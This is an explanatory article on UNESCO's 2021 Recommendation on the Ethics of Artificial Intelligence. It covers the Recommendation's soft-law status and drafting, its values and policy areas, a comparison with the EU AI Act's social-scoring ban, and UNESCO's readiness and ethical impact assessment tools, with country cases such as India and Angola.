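# UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

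## What the Recommendation asks of states and what force it has

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out, in 141 numbered paragraphs, how governments should develop, buy, use and regulate AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021. UNESCO published the text as *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It also offers guidance to companies, universities and other users of AI, but most of its provisions concern governments, both as regulators and as users of AI. States have no legal duty to carry out those provisions, but every member state is legally required to put the text before its own authorities and report on what it has done about it.

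UNESCO dates from 1945. Its General Conference, in which each member state has one vote, meets every two years to decide policy. An Executive Board of 58 states oversees the work between sessions, and a Director-General runs the staff. Article I of the founding treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), bars UNESCO from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. It therefore seeks to influence governments through advice, research, training and agreed standards.

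### Soft law, and the hard duties around it

Hard law consists of binding rules, such as a statute or a treaty in force. Soft law consists of international norms that states have agreed on without creating a legal duty to follow them. UNESCO produces both. Its conventions are treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Its recommendations apply to all member states from the day of adoption, without ratification, but do not legally oblige any state to follow their content.

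The voting rules reflect the difference between a convention and a recommendation. Article IV, paragraph 4, of UNESCO's Constitution requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference for a convention and a simple majority for a recommendation. If a draft convention wins a simple majority but not two thirds, the rules of procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) allow the Conference to turn it into a draft recommendation. The same rules define a recommendation as a text in which the Conference "formulates principles and norms" and invites states to take whatever legislative or other steps are needed to apply them.

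A UNESCO recommendation has less force than a convention but can cover more states. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024), an internal evaluation, reports that the 2001 convention on underwater cultural heritage had 76 states parties, while the 2015 recommendation on museums covered all 194 members that UNESCO then had. A convention can also reach nearly every state, as the World Heritage Convention has, but each government has to decide to join.

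The Recommendation is explicitly voluntary. Its opening resolution recommends that member states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", a phrase absent from the general definition of a recommendation in UNESCO's rules of procedure. The phrase applies only to these provisions and does not affect the duties that states already owe under UNESCO's Constitution, two of which are relevant here. The Constitution is a treaty and therefore hard law.

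- **Submission.** Under Article IV, paragraph 4, each member state "shall submit" a recommendation to its competent authorities within one year of the close of the session that adopted it. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so the period ran out on 24 November 2022. The article does not identify the authorities, and it does not oblige them to act on what they receive.
- **Reporting.** Under Article VIII, in the wording of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1945) as amended in 1972, each member state "shall submit" reports on the action it has taken upon recommendations and conventions. The General Conference fixes the timing and the form.

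The reports go to the Executive Board. Under older editions of the rules, the General Conference considered them directly, but Donders and Tararas (2021), in *Mainstreaming Science and Human Rights in UNESCO*, quote the amended Article 18, under which the Conference entrusts the examination to the Board. The Board consists of states, so governments examine each other's reports. Donders and Tararas contrast this with the UN human rights treaties, under which committees of experts examine states' reports.

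Whether a UNESCO instrument is binding does not determine whether states must report on it. Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders note that all member states must report every four years on the three recommendations on culture, although the content binds none of them. Parties to the underwater heritage convention are bound by its content but report on it voluntarily.

A government that fails to report faces few consequences. UNESCO's Constitution sets no penalty comparable to the one for unpaid contributions, under which a member state that falls far enough behind loses its vote in the General Conference unless the Conference accepts that the cause was beyond its control (Article IV, paragraph 8). Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide to the organisation's education texts, describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations. That describes the expectation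 fairly, but a person harmed by an AI system could not enforce it in court. They would need to rely on a national statute or a human rights treaty that the state has ratified. Paragraph 141 preserves these other sources of law by barring any reading of the Recommendation that replaces or alters a state's obligations under international law.

### Drafting and adoption

The General Conference ordered the Recommendation in November 2019. The rules of procedure forbid a vote on a recommendation before the next ordinary session, which fell in November 2021, so the drafters had the shortest timetable available. The Director-General appointed a group of 24 experts, who wrote a first draft in 2020 and revised it after a public consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. Then 48 governments, a quarter of the membership, sent written comments. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft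 text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021), the revised draft went to all member states in March 2021, before a special committee of technical and legal experts appointed by the states met.

That committee negotiated the text online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021 (the dates on UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting*, 2021), and 102 member states took part. The other 91 accepted the text in November without having helped to negotiate it in that committee.

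Some of the changes to the experts' draft are in the preamble, where one clause lists the foundations on which norms for AI rest. The experts' version, UNESCO (2020), put ethics first, followed by human rights, with international and national legal frameworks further down. The version that the committee approved, UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), puts international and national legal frameworks first, human rights second and ethics third. A neighbouring clause on media literacy gained references to disinformation, hate speech and the misuse of personal data. The adopted text kept both clauses unchanged. The new order matters to anyone applying the Recommendation because many of its firmer provisions rest on law that states had already accepted.

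Press accounts, such as India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement on the Ethics* (2021), commonly report that 193 states adopted the Recommendation. That figure is the size of UNESCO's membership at the time. The Conference adopted the text by acclamation, meaning that no state called for a vote and the chair declared the text adopted. No state signed or ratified it. Acclamation is good evidence that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, but weak evidence that any particular government supported a particular paragraph or meant to act on it.

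The United States was outside the 193. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and followed the proceedings as an observer, so the country that was home to many of the largest AI companies had no vote and, as a non-member, no duty to submit the text to its authorities or to report. (It rejoined in 2023 and gave notice of a new withdrawal in 2025.)

### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation moves from the general to the particular. Four values come first: human rights and dignity; the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles then give the values a more practical form:

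1. proportionality and doing no harm
2. safety and security
3. fairness and non-discrimination
4. sustainability
5. privacy and data protection
6. human oversight and determination
7. transparency and explainability
8. responsibility and accountability
9. awareness and literacy
10. adaptive governance with many stakeholders

The Recommendation does not rank its values and principles. Paragraph 11 acknowledges that they can conflict, as when explaining a decision would expose someone's private data, and leaves them to be balanced case by case within the limits of human rights law.

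The eleven policy areas hold the actions for governments, and they make up more than half of the document.

| Policy area | Paragraphs | What states should do, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethical impact assessment | 50–53 | Assess AI systems for their effects on people, rights and the environment |
| 2. Ethical governance and stewardship | 54–70 | Set up oversight, redress and rules on liability |
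| 3. Data policy | 71–77 | Protect personal data, check the quality of training data, open up public data |
| 4. Development and international cooperation | 78–83 | Share expertise, funding and data with poorer countries |
| 5. Environment and ecosystems | 84–86 | Measure and reduce the footprint of AI |
| 6. Gender | 87–93 | Pay for women's participation and remove stereotypes from systems |
| 7. Culture | 94–100 | Protect languages, heritage and the visibility of local content |
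| 8. Education and research | 101–111 | Teach AI literacy and train researchers in ethics |
| 9. Communication and information | 112–115 | Protect free expression and let users appeal against content removal |
| 10. Economy and labour | 116–120 | Retrain workers and prevent abuse of market power |
| 11. Health and social well-being | 121–130 | Regulate medical AI and keep final treatment decisions with people |

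Governance is the longest area, with 17 paragraphs, and the environment is the shortest, with three. But one of those three contains some of the strongest language in the document. In paragraph 49, UNESCO also promised states two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice: a readiness assessment for whole countries and an ethical impact assessment for single systems.

### How to read a clause

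Whether a clause can guide an official or only expresses a hope depends on whom it addresses, which verb it uses, whether an outsider could check that a state has complied, and what happens if the state has not.

Many of the Recommendation's clauses address states and begin with "Member States should". Others address "AI actors", a term that paragraph 2 defines broadly enough to include end-users as well as engineers and companies. Some are in the passive voice and do not specify an addressee.

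The Recommendation's verbs range roughly from weak to strong. The weakest wording says that states "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an AI observatory (paragraph 134) and "are encouraged to" develop national AI strategies (paragraph 56). The usual verb is "should". "Must" is rare and tends to appear where a state already has a duty under other law, so its force comes from the underlying treaty. For example, new legislation on AI "must comply" with human rights obligations (paragraph 61).

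UNESCO provides no complaints body, penalty or procedure for naming a state in default, whichever clause the state breaches. Paragraph 131 leaves monitoring to the states, with UNESCO's help. In practice, the clauses therefore differ only on the first three questions, and the firmest provisions differ considerably from one another on these.

Paragraph 68 is the easiest to check. When states write liability rules, ultimate responsibility must always lie with a natural or legal person, and AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". A lawyer can tell whether a country has complied by reading its statutes. Compliance also takes little effort, since a state that never considered making an AI system a legal person need do nothing.

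Under paragraph 88, member states should dedicate funds in their public budgets to "gender-responsive schemes" and include a gender action plan in their national digital policies. Outsiders can check for the budget line and the plan, but the paragraph sets no minimum for the funding, so a token sum would satisfy the wording.

Paragraph 57 sets out the clearest sequence of steps, under which member states and public authorities should openly assess their existing and proposed AI systems. They should ask first whether using AI is appropriate, then which method to use, and then whether the system would breach the state's human rights obligations. If it would, they should prohibit its use. However, the public body that wants the system is also the one that judges it. An outsider can check whether the authority carried out and published an assessment, but has to turn to human rights law to judge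 whether it reached the right answer.

Under paragraph 86, states should ensure that AI actors favour methods that use data, energy and resources efficiently. They should also require evidence that an application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards can justify its use. Where such evidence is missing, the precautionary principle "must be favoured", so doubt counts against going ahead. This is one of the few uses of "must" in the Recommendation that go beyond restating existing human rights duties. Where the negative effects on the environment are disproportionate, AI "should not be used". But UNESCO sets no threshold for disproportion, such as tonnes of carbon, so a ministry could approve almost any data centre by finding its effects proportionate.

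Under paragraph 36, people should not, "as a rule", cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The phrase allows exceptions, but the paragraph lists none. Paragraph 26 is stricter, stating that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. Neither paragraph explains how much a human must do. A doctor who studies a case and an official who approves two hundred recommendations an hour both make a final determination in the literal sense. The Recommendation has no separate clause on weapons, where the issue is perhaps most serious.

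### Social scoring in the Recommendation and in the EU AI Act

Paragraph 26 ends with the Recommendation's best-known sentence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." UNESCO announced this in 2021 as an explicit ban, but the Recommendation is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its prohibition on social scoring, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025.

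| Question | Recommendation, paragraph 26 | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed? | Nobody by name; under paragraph 9, all actors in the life cycle of an AI system | Anyone who sells, puts into service or uses such a system in the EU, public or private |
| Which verb? | "should not be used" | "shall be prohibited" |
| What counts as social scoring? | No definition | Rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment |
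| Who checks? | The state, in its own reports | National supervisory authorities |
| What follows a breach? | No sanction | For companies, a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Unlike paragraph 26, the Act defines the scoring it bans. A score is unlawful if it leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. If a city deducted points from residents for unpaid parking fines and used the totals to allocate nursery places, it would break the Act's ban, and few readers would doubt that paragraph 26 also applies. If a bank scored loan applicants on their repayment history, the Act would generally treat this as a high-risk use with its own requirements rather than ban it. To decide whether paragraph 26 covers the bank, an official would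 need a definition from elsewhere, and two governments could choose different ones and both report that they comply.

On paper, the Recommendation is wider than the Act. The Act's ban on social scoring allows scoring that is justified and proportionate, while paragraph 26 has no exceptions. The Act also contains no general ban on mass surveillance. It restricts particular practices, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, which it allows in listed cases, and it does not cover systems used solely for national security. A state outside the EU that wants to take paragraph 26 seriously would probably do best to treat it as a statement of aim and write the missing definition, responsible authority and penalty into national law.

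### Objections to the wording

The gaps in paragraph 26 recur across the document, and critics noticed them before adoption. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation based in London, reviewed the final draft, and its complaint about wording centres on undefined terms such as "appropriate measures". Under paragraph 52, for example, states and businesses should "implement appropriate measures to monitor all phases" of an AI system's life. Either an annual questionnaire or a permanent inspectorate might qualify, so a government can choose the cheaper option and still claim to have acted.

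The Recommendation's breadth is also a risk. Donders and Tararas warned that the many broad principles in an earlier UNESCO text, the 2017 Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, could discourage implementation without clear guidance or much state practice, and leave the instrument an "empty shell". The AI Recommendation also contains many broad principles, and its eleven policy areas affect the work of almost every ministry.

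Its defenders answer that only a broad text could win agreement from governments with very different legal systems and views of the state, and that precise language about a fast-moving technology dates quickly. UNESCO gives the second reason in paragraph 2, where it declines to give a single definition of AI because the definition would have to change with the technology. That reasoning has held up well, since the paragraph's description of systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour" still covers the chatbots and software agents of 2026.

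The defence is less convincing for duties. "Appropriate measures" is vague about what a government must do, and technical change doesn't justify that vagueness. The drafters were more exact in paragraph 73, which lists what a data protection framework should contain, including independent oversight and a right for people to access and erase their personal data in AI systems. None of this depends on how the systems work. The argument that vague wording helped secure agreement is harder to test, since nobody can know which states would have objected to a stricter text. Adoption required only a simple majority, so a stricter text could have passed without some states' support, but it would have lacked the unanimity that gives soft law much of its standing.

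The Recommendation also has gaps because of its age. The committee finished its work 17 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the text contains no duties specific to general-purpose models, the large systems that one company trains and thousands of others build into their own products. It has no rules on what the developer of such a model must tell those who build on it, on testing for dangerous capabilities before release, on reporting serious incidents, or on protecting a model from theft. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no chapter on these models either, but EU legislators could add one because the text was still being negotiated.

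Several general clauses address part of the problem. AI actors should broadly test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market (paragraph 51). States should help develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" (paragraph 64) and should ensure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a machine (paragraph 127). These clauses do not settle who is responsible when a fault in a general-purpose model causes harm in someone else's product. Paragraph 42 assigns responsibility to AI actors "corresponding to their role", and a government that wants a usable rule will have to decide how to divide that responsibility between the developer, the company that adapted the model and the public body that bought the resulting product.

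## Assessing a country's readiness

Before a government writes missing definitions and duties into national law, it needs to know which laws, institutions and skills it already has. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire for finding this out. In paragraph 49, UNESCO promises it only to "interested Member States", so no country has to go through an assessment. Paragraph 131 also lists the assessment as a form of help with monitoring. UNESCO launched the tool in Prague in December 2022 and published the questions and instructions in *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). An assessment produces a country report and a roadmap, but no certificate or grade.

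### From request to roadmap

A country enters the programme at its government's request or after consultations between UNESCO's headquarters and field offices. The annex to the methodology then outlines a sequence of steps, which UNESCO offers as an example for its field offices to adapt:

1. UNESCO secures high-level political support, so that government agencies cooperate with the assessors.
2. It sets up a national stakeholder team. Ideally this includes UNESCO staff, the country's National Commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and the private sector.
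3. A local consultant or organisation coordinates the team and consolidates its answers.
4. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team, which agrees on a plan with milestones.
5. The team collects laws, policies and statistics. At a mid-term workshop it reviews what is missing, and it may go back to senior officials for data that were hard to obtain.
6. At a concluding workshop, a wider group comments on a draft of the country report.
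7. UNESCO publishes the final report on its online observatory. The report includes a roadmap, designed in consultation with the government, of the institutions that the country needs to build or strengthen.

The methodology is not entirely consistent about who conducts the assessment. Its main text says an independent consultant or research organisation will, while the annex says only that a consultant "could be hired", and that one person might cover several countries if funds are short. UNESCO can also send specialists from AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network it launched in February 2024, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

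The concluding workshop is the main form of validation. Participants can point out errors in the draft, but the methodology does not require anyone to check the answers against independent evidence.

### The five dimensions

The questionnaire opens with five general questions, such as whether the government tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. Around ninety main questions and indicators follow, grouped into five dimensions. For qualitative questions, the team describes a law or policy and links to it. Many of the quantitative indicators draw on public data sets, and UNESCO can fill in some of these before the team starts.

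In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) described obstacles that assessments had found in each dimension. The table lists some of these obstacles beside sample questions.

| Dimension | Sample questions | An obstacle found |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Are there laws or policies on buying AI systems? Can people use freedom of information law to ask how public bodies use AI? | Chile: weak coordination between ministries on data |
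| Social and cultural | How large is the gender gap in internet use? Is there online material for training AI systems in every official language? | Senegal: women make up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics |
| Scientific and educational | How many publications on AI ethics are there per capita? Are there policies on training teachers to teach technology ethics? | South Africa: 15% of people have basic computing skills, against a global average of about 44% |
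| Economic | What share of job vacancies require AI skills? Is there a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? | Indonesia: research and development receives 0.2% of GDP |
| Technical | What share of the population has electricity? How many data centres are there per capita? | Kenya: internet connectivity is 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones |

Much of the technical dimension measures general development, such as electricity and mobile subscriptions. These indicators matter a great deal in some countries but hardly distinguish between others. The indicators of computing power are the number of data centres and the distance to the nearest one. They do not include the number of chips suited to AI, so a country with many conventional data centres could look better equipped than it is. The questionnaire also has no questions about general-purpose models.

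At least one economic indicator needs correcting before use. It measures companies' spending on AI services as a share of intermediate consumption in industry code 62. UNESCO's footnote defines that code as securities and commodity brokers, but a later indicator in the same dimension uses it for computer programming and consultancy. A consultant who followed the footnote would collect figures for the wrong industry.

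### How one question opens up

The first legal question is whether the country has a national AI strategy. A yes alone would mean little, so UNESCO adds ten sub-questions. Four cover whether the strategy has a detailed implementation plan, a budget for its measures, provisions for monitoring and evaluation, and a dedicated body to lead the work. Another is whether it requires an impact assessment before AI systems are used in certain domains. The remaining five cover ethics, human rights, the diversity of the drafting team, consultation, and whether anyone has assessed the strategy's efficacy.

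A country's strategy might have a chapter on ethics, refer to human rights and follow a public consultation, but have no budget, plan or lead body. Its government would answer yes to the main question and no to most of the sub-questions about delivery. It would learn from this that it needs to talk to the finance ministry before commissioning more principles.

The sub-question on efficacy, which appears under most of the laws and policies in the questionnaire, covers only whether an evaluation exists, not what it found. A team could truthfully answer yes for a data protection law that an auditor had judged useless. UNESCO does ask for a link to the evaluation, so readers can check the findings.

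A country without an AI strategy can list laws that affect AI indirectly, such as those on privacy or discrimination. Cambodia is roughly in this position. It has no finalised national AI strategy but is working on personal data and cybersecurity laws, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies.

*Why Namibia’s AI Future Won’t Be Found in a Report*, an opinion piece in The Namibian, objected to this mixing of AI policy with general digital policy, pointing out that the United States leads the world in AI without a unified federal data protection law. The objection seems overstated in Namibia's case. In a passage of the country's readiness report quoted in van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*, the assessors treat the draft data protection bill as groundwork and then call for specific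 AI regulations and a national institute for responsible AI.

### India: from consultation to recommendations

UNESCO assessed India in partnership with the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work. According to UNESCO (2026), more than 600 people from government, startups, research and civil society contributed through five consultations in Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Guwahati. Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Edition 74 January 2026* (2026) gives the number as more than 650. The assessors also used desk research, focus groups and interviews. The process took 18 months, and UNESCO and the ministry launched the report in New Delhi on 16 February 2026.

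Some participants had specific complaints. The Mainstream's *India Undergoes AI Readiness Review Using UNESCO’s Global Framework*, written around the time of the last consultation in June 2025, cites people familiar with the discussions who said that India lacks a coherent policy on sharing data between the states, the central government and private companies, and that its copyright laws date from the age of print. B Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, warned that bias in India is far more complex than in the United States and that nobody has recorded it systematically.

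The report has two parts, a diagnosis and a set of policy recommendations. At the launch, UNESCO highlighted India's 16% share of the world's AI talent and the more than 86,000 AI patents filed since 2010. Both are national totals, whereas the questionnaire uses per capita figures for AI researchers and patents granted. India has roughly 18% of the world's people, so 16% of the talent is slightly less than its share. According to the diagnosis, India needs a comprehensive analysis of what its laws fail to cover and better planning for workers whose jobs AI will change, particularly in the informal sector. Smaller cities have yet to benefit fully from government schemes for computing power, as Outlook Business' *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness* reported.

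Several recommendations correspond to items in the questionnaire. The report recommends mandatory, routine AI training for public employees, and one sub-question is whether digital skills training is mandatory for new employees. The questionnaire also covers diversity in the AI workforce and the environmental effects of AI infrastructure, which are both subjects of recommendations. Other recommendations seem to come more from the consultations, such as closer coordination between the central government and the states, and wider access to data through AIKosh, a government platform for data sets. None of the eight recommendations that UNESCO listed at the launch mentions copyright, although the proposed review of risks and laws could cover it.

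The ministry was a partner in an assessment of its own policies. At the time of the last consultation, months before the report came out, Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, described the exercise as a way to promote light-touch regulation. Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India's AI readiness* later reported that participants backed the government's principle-based approach but wanted a clearer review of regulatory gaps. The ministry's role is a reason to look for findings it might have preferred to avoid, though it does not show that the ministry steered the result. The call for a legal gap analysis may be one such finding.

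### Angola: three scores from the same answers

Reducing the questionnaire to a single number can hide the difference between full and partial preparation, as it did for Angola. allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026), a story from the Angola Press Agency, put the country's level of preparation at "more than 83%". UNESCO's national consultant, Vicente Lopes, had said that Angola was prepared on 50.9% of the indicators analysed, partially prepared on 32.7% and not prepared on 16%. The 83% figure matches the sum of the first two percentages, so it counts partial preparation as full.

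| How partial preparation counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As full | 50.9 + 32.7 | 83.6% |
| As half | 50.9 + (32.7 ÷ 2) | about 67% |
| As nothing | 50.9 | 50.9% |

UNESCO's methodology gives no basis for choosing among these scores, because it has no weights, pass mark or formula for a total. The percentages would fit a list of 55 indicators split 28, 18 and 9, although the story gives no counts. If that is right, each indicator is worth 1.8 points, whether it concerns a basic legal safeguard or broadband speed.

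Lopes's list of gaps is more useful to a government than the percentage. Angola had too few skilled people, its ministries and sectors coordinated poorly, and it had no guiding document for AI, though a law was forthcoming.

A single score can also lead readers to compare countries. UNESCO states that the aim is "not to rank countries against each other", although it does envisage comparisons on specific topics so that countries can learn from one another. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) also classes the tool as a diagnostic process for one country, not a fixed rubric for comparing policies. Any comparison of Angola's 83% with another country's percentage would partly reflect differences in how the two teams graded.

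Even indices designed for ranking can disagree widely. Telecom Live's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* reports that the consultancy Oxford Insights, whose index covers governance and public-sector capability among other things, placed India 27th in the world for government readiness. Stanford University placed it in the top three for the vibrancy of its AI sector, citing talent, research and startups.

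### Started, completed and published

Reported figures for uptake depend on what UNESCO is counting. In 2023, it planned to support more than 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. For 2024, UNESCO reported helping 60 member states bring the Recommendation's principles into their laws and policies, a broader category than readiness assessments.

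The clearest count of completed and ongoing assessments dates from mid-2025, when Eunsong Kim, a UNESCO official for South Asia, told The Mainstream that ten countries had completed reports and 72 others had assessments under way. About one in eight of the 82 assessments started had therefore been finished. In November 2025 UNESCO said less precisely that the assessment was "currently being implemented in over 70 countries".

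More reports have followed, including those on Bangladesh, India and Angola, while Kazakhstan began its assessment only in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). Reports can also be published some time after they are completed. Cambodia's is dated 2025, but the OECD's database did not list it until 28 May 2026. A figure of around 80 countries is therefore evidence that many governments have agreed to begin an assessment, but it gives little indication of how many have a public report.

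### How assessments go wrong

The assessors rely heavily on what governments tell them. In Angola, the telecommunications ministry initiated the study, and experts linked to the ministry carried it out with UNESCO's support. An outsider can fairly easily check an answer based on a statute or an international data set, but a claim that the government informs people when AI makes decisions about them is much harder to verify. A report that cites many laws but offers no evidence that anyone enforces them is a warning sign. Members of the national team from outside government are in the best position to challenge such answers, unless the ministry chose them because they agree with it.

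Missing data are a second problem. UNESCO accepts that a team may be unable to answer every question, and asks only for enough information to cover each category. Where an international data set omits a country, the team can use local figures, "even if not fully comparable". UNESCO hopes that visible gaps will encourage governments to collect the data. However, a percentage like Angola's can hide these gaps, because unanswered indicators do not lower the score if the team leaves them out of the total. To judge a percentage, readers therefore need to know how many indicators it is based on, and the year and origin of the figures.

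The programme also depends on a few donors. According to UNESCO's 2025 submission, the McGovern Foundation's grants cover 15 countries in three rounds, the Japanese government's cover 24, and a European Commission project covers 18. If no country is counted twice, the total would be 57, most of the "over 70". According to the methodology, each assessment will be adapted to the available budget, and the results can differ in depth. India's assessment took 18 months, while Angola's took six.

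Some reports may not lead to any action. UNESCO describes the process as cyclical, but a second assessment is optional and the methodology sets no deadline for carrying out the roadmap. The opinion piece in The Namibian called for a shift from "repetitive reporting" to practical implementation, with investment in infrastructure, training and research. The sub-questions on national strategies can be used to test the roadmap, by checking whether each action has a responsible body, a budget and a means of monitoring. India's report meets the first condition by assigning institutional responsibilities. The third round of McGovern funding includes money for follow-up and for a synthesis of completed assessments.

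A government may also face two similar assessments from the UN system. Since 2024 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has run its own AI Landscape Assessments, which it describes as complementing UNESCO's tool. Digital Watch's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* summarises the one on Montenegro, which examined the government as a user of AI, the government as an enabler of AI, and ethical development. Unlike UNESCO's methodology, it gave scores, including 2.4 out of 5 for the government as a user. Its topics overlap considerably with UNESCO's dimensions, and in a small administration the same few officials would probably have to answer both sets of questions. The two agencies do cooperate. For example, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), which appeared on UNDP's website, builds on UNESCO's Recommendation. A government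 that has completed one assessment should ask for the second to reuse its answers.

### Readiness when AI is already in use

A more basic criticism is that the idea of readiness suggests a country prepares first and adopts AI afterwards. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), which draws on 26 of its assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, argues that this order no longer holds because AI enters public systems through procurement, vendors' platforms and infrastructure choices, whether or not a strategy exists. It instead treats readiness as a way to diagnose which missing conditions hold a country back, where it is growing dependent on suppliers, and what it needs to steer the adoption already happening. UNDP notes that the 26 countries are not a representative sample, and it does not rank them or add up their scores.

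Montenegro illustrates UNDP's argument. In 2024 it had no national AI strategy, but individual officials were already using tools such as ChatGPT. The country would have answered no to the first legal question on UNESCO's questionnaire, and no later question would have required it to list the AI systems its public bodies already used. UNESCO does ask about procurement rules and whether companies' AI services are domestic or imported, and paragraph 49 of the Recommendation describes readiness as "a dynamic status". But a country team that wants to act on UNDP's argument would have to add an inventory of current systems, with the supplier and purpose of each. The methodology allows this, since it encourages teams to go beyond the set questions.

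UNESCO's questionnaire covers whether training data exist in a country's official and indigenous languages, but not how well AI systems perform in those languages. According to UNESCO, farming tools in Senegal that were trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas failed in rural settings and local languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. The panel suggests that countries could measure these problems themselves with test sets developed with native speakers.

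## Assessing the ethical impact of one AI system

A country with sound laws and capable institutions can still buy a harmful AI system. UNESCO's second tool, the ethical impact assessment (EIA), therefore applies to a single system. The officials who want to buy the system answer questions about its purpose, its design and the people it will affect. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) contains the questions and guidance on rating the answers.

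### What paragraphs 50 to 53 ask of governments

In paragraph 50 of the Recommendation, UNESCO (2021) calls on member states to introduce frameworks for impact assessments. These should identify the benefits and risks of AI systems, including effects on human rights, labour rights and the environment, and help citizens take part. Paragraph 51 also calls for "enforceable transparency protocols", which should extend to information of public interest that private companies hold. Under paragraph 53, governments should adopt "a regulatory framework that sets out a procedure" for assessments, particularly by public authorities. The procedure should include external review of AI systems and be open to the public "where appropriate". States should also require public authorities to keep monitoring the systems they deploy.

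A ministry that filled in UNESCO's form for every AI system it bought would meet only part of this policy area, because it would still need a legal procedure, an outside reviewer and a duty to monitor. Anyone judging a state on this area should look for the statute or regulation before counting completed forms.

Officials who draft such a regulation should quote the Recommendation itself, because the 2023 document misquotes it in places. It adds "redressal" to the measures in paragraph 50 and drops "scientific" from paragraph 26, under which AI methods should have "rigorous scientific foundations".

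### Who answers, and when

The tool is mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, although companies that develop them can use it too. UNESCO wants the assessment to begin at the design stage, when the team can still decide it does not need AI. The team reviews its answers while choosing a supplier and writing the contract, and again at regular intervals after deployment.

Buyers often cannot answer every question. A team that does not own the data or know yet what the system will look like can describe the project, screen it for proportionality and assign some of the roles. It can send most of the other questions to bidders and use their answers as a selection criterion, or leave those questions until it has chosen a supplier. A team that provides its own data can answer more, including most of the privacy questions. UNESCO lets the buyer decide how to divide this work. It encourages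 public bodies to publish the completed assessment, but they can use the tool without doing so.

### The scoping questions

The project description covers the problem the system should solve, who will use it, and whether users can opt out of, challenge or reverse its output. The team also lists the models and data the system depends on, including off-the-shelf models such as ChatGPT, and the risk each one brings. Buyers can therefore record problems inherited from a general-purpose model.

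The proportionality screening comes next. It covers whether the team has considered options that do not use an algorithm and, if so, why it prefers AI. It also covers whether the team considered computationally simpler methods and what limits it has placed on the project's scope. Further questions address social scoring, mass surveillance, decisions that are hard to reverse, and effects on fundamental human rights.

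Under project governance, the team identifies who makes the final decisions and who is responsible for each major part of the project. Its members also use a worksheet from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, to consider how their own backgrounds might lead them to overlook harms. The stakeholder plan covers which groups the system is most likely to affect, which have "the least power to influence the development of this tool", and how much their views will count.

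According to UNESCO's introduction, the team should use this part to establish, before continuing, that the Recommendation does not prohibit the project and that the approach is proportionate. But no single answer on the form leads to an instruction to stop. The item on social scoring also includes a question about safeguards, so a team that answered yes could describe some safeguards and continue.

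### The principles and the ratings

The scoping part covers two of the Recommendation's ten principles, proportionality and multi-stakeholder governance. Seven chapters deal with the other eight.

| Chapter | Sample questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | If someone corrupted the training data or manipulated the system, how would you know? |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and diversity | Have you tested the algorithm with different groups, and did its accuracy differ between them? |
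| Sustainability | Have you measured the system's power consumption? How will you dispose of the hardware? |
| Privacy and data protection | Did you assess in advance whether each type of data is necessary? Can users have their data deleted? |
| Human oversight | Does a human check decisions before they take effect? Who can override the system? |
| Transparency and accountability | Can people appeal? How long will it take to review a complaint and correct a decision? |
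| Awareness and literacy | Can the public find information about the system online, in suitable language? |

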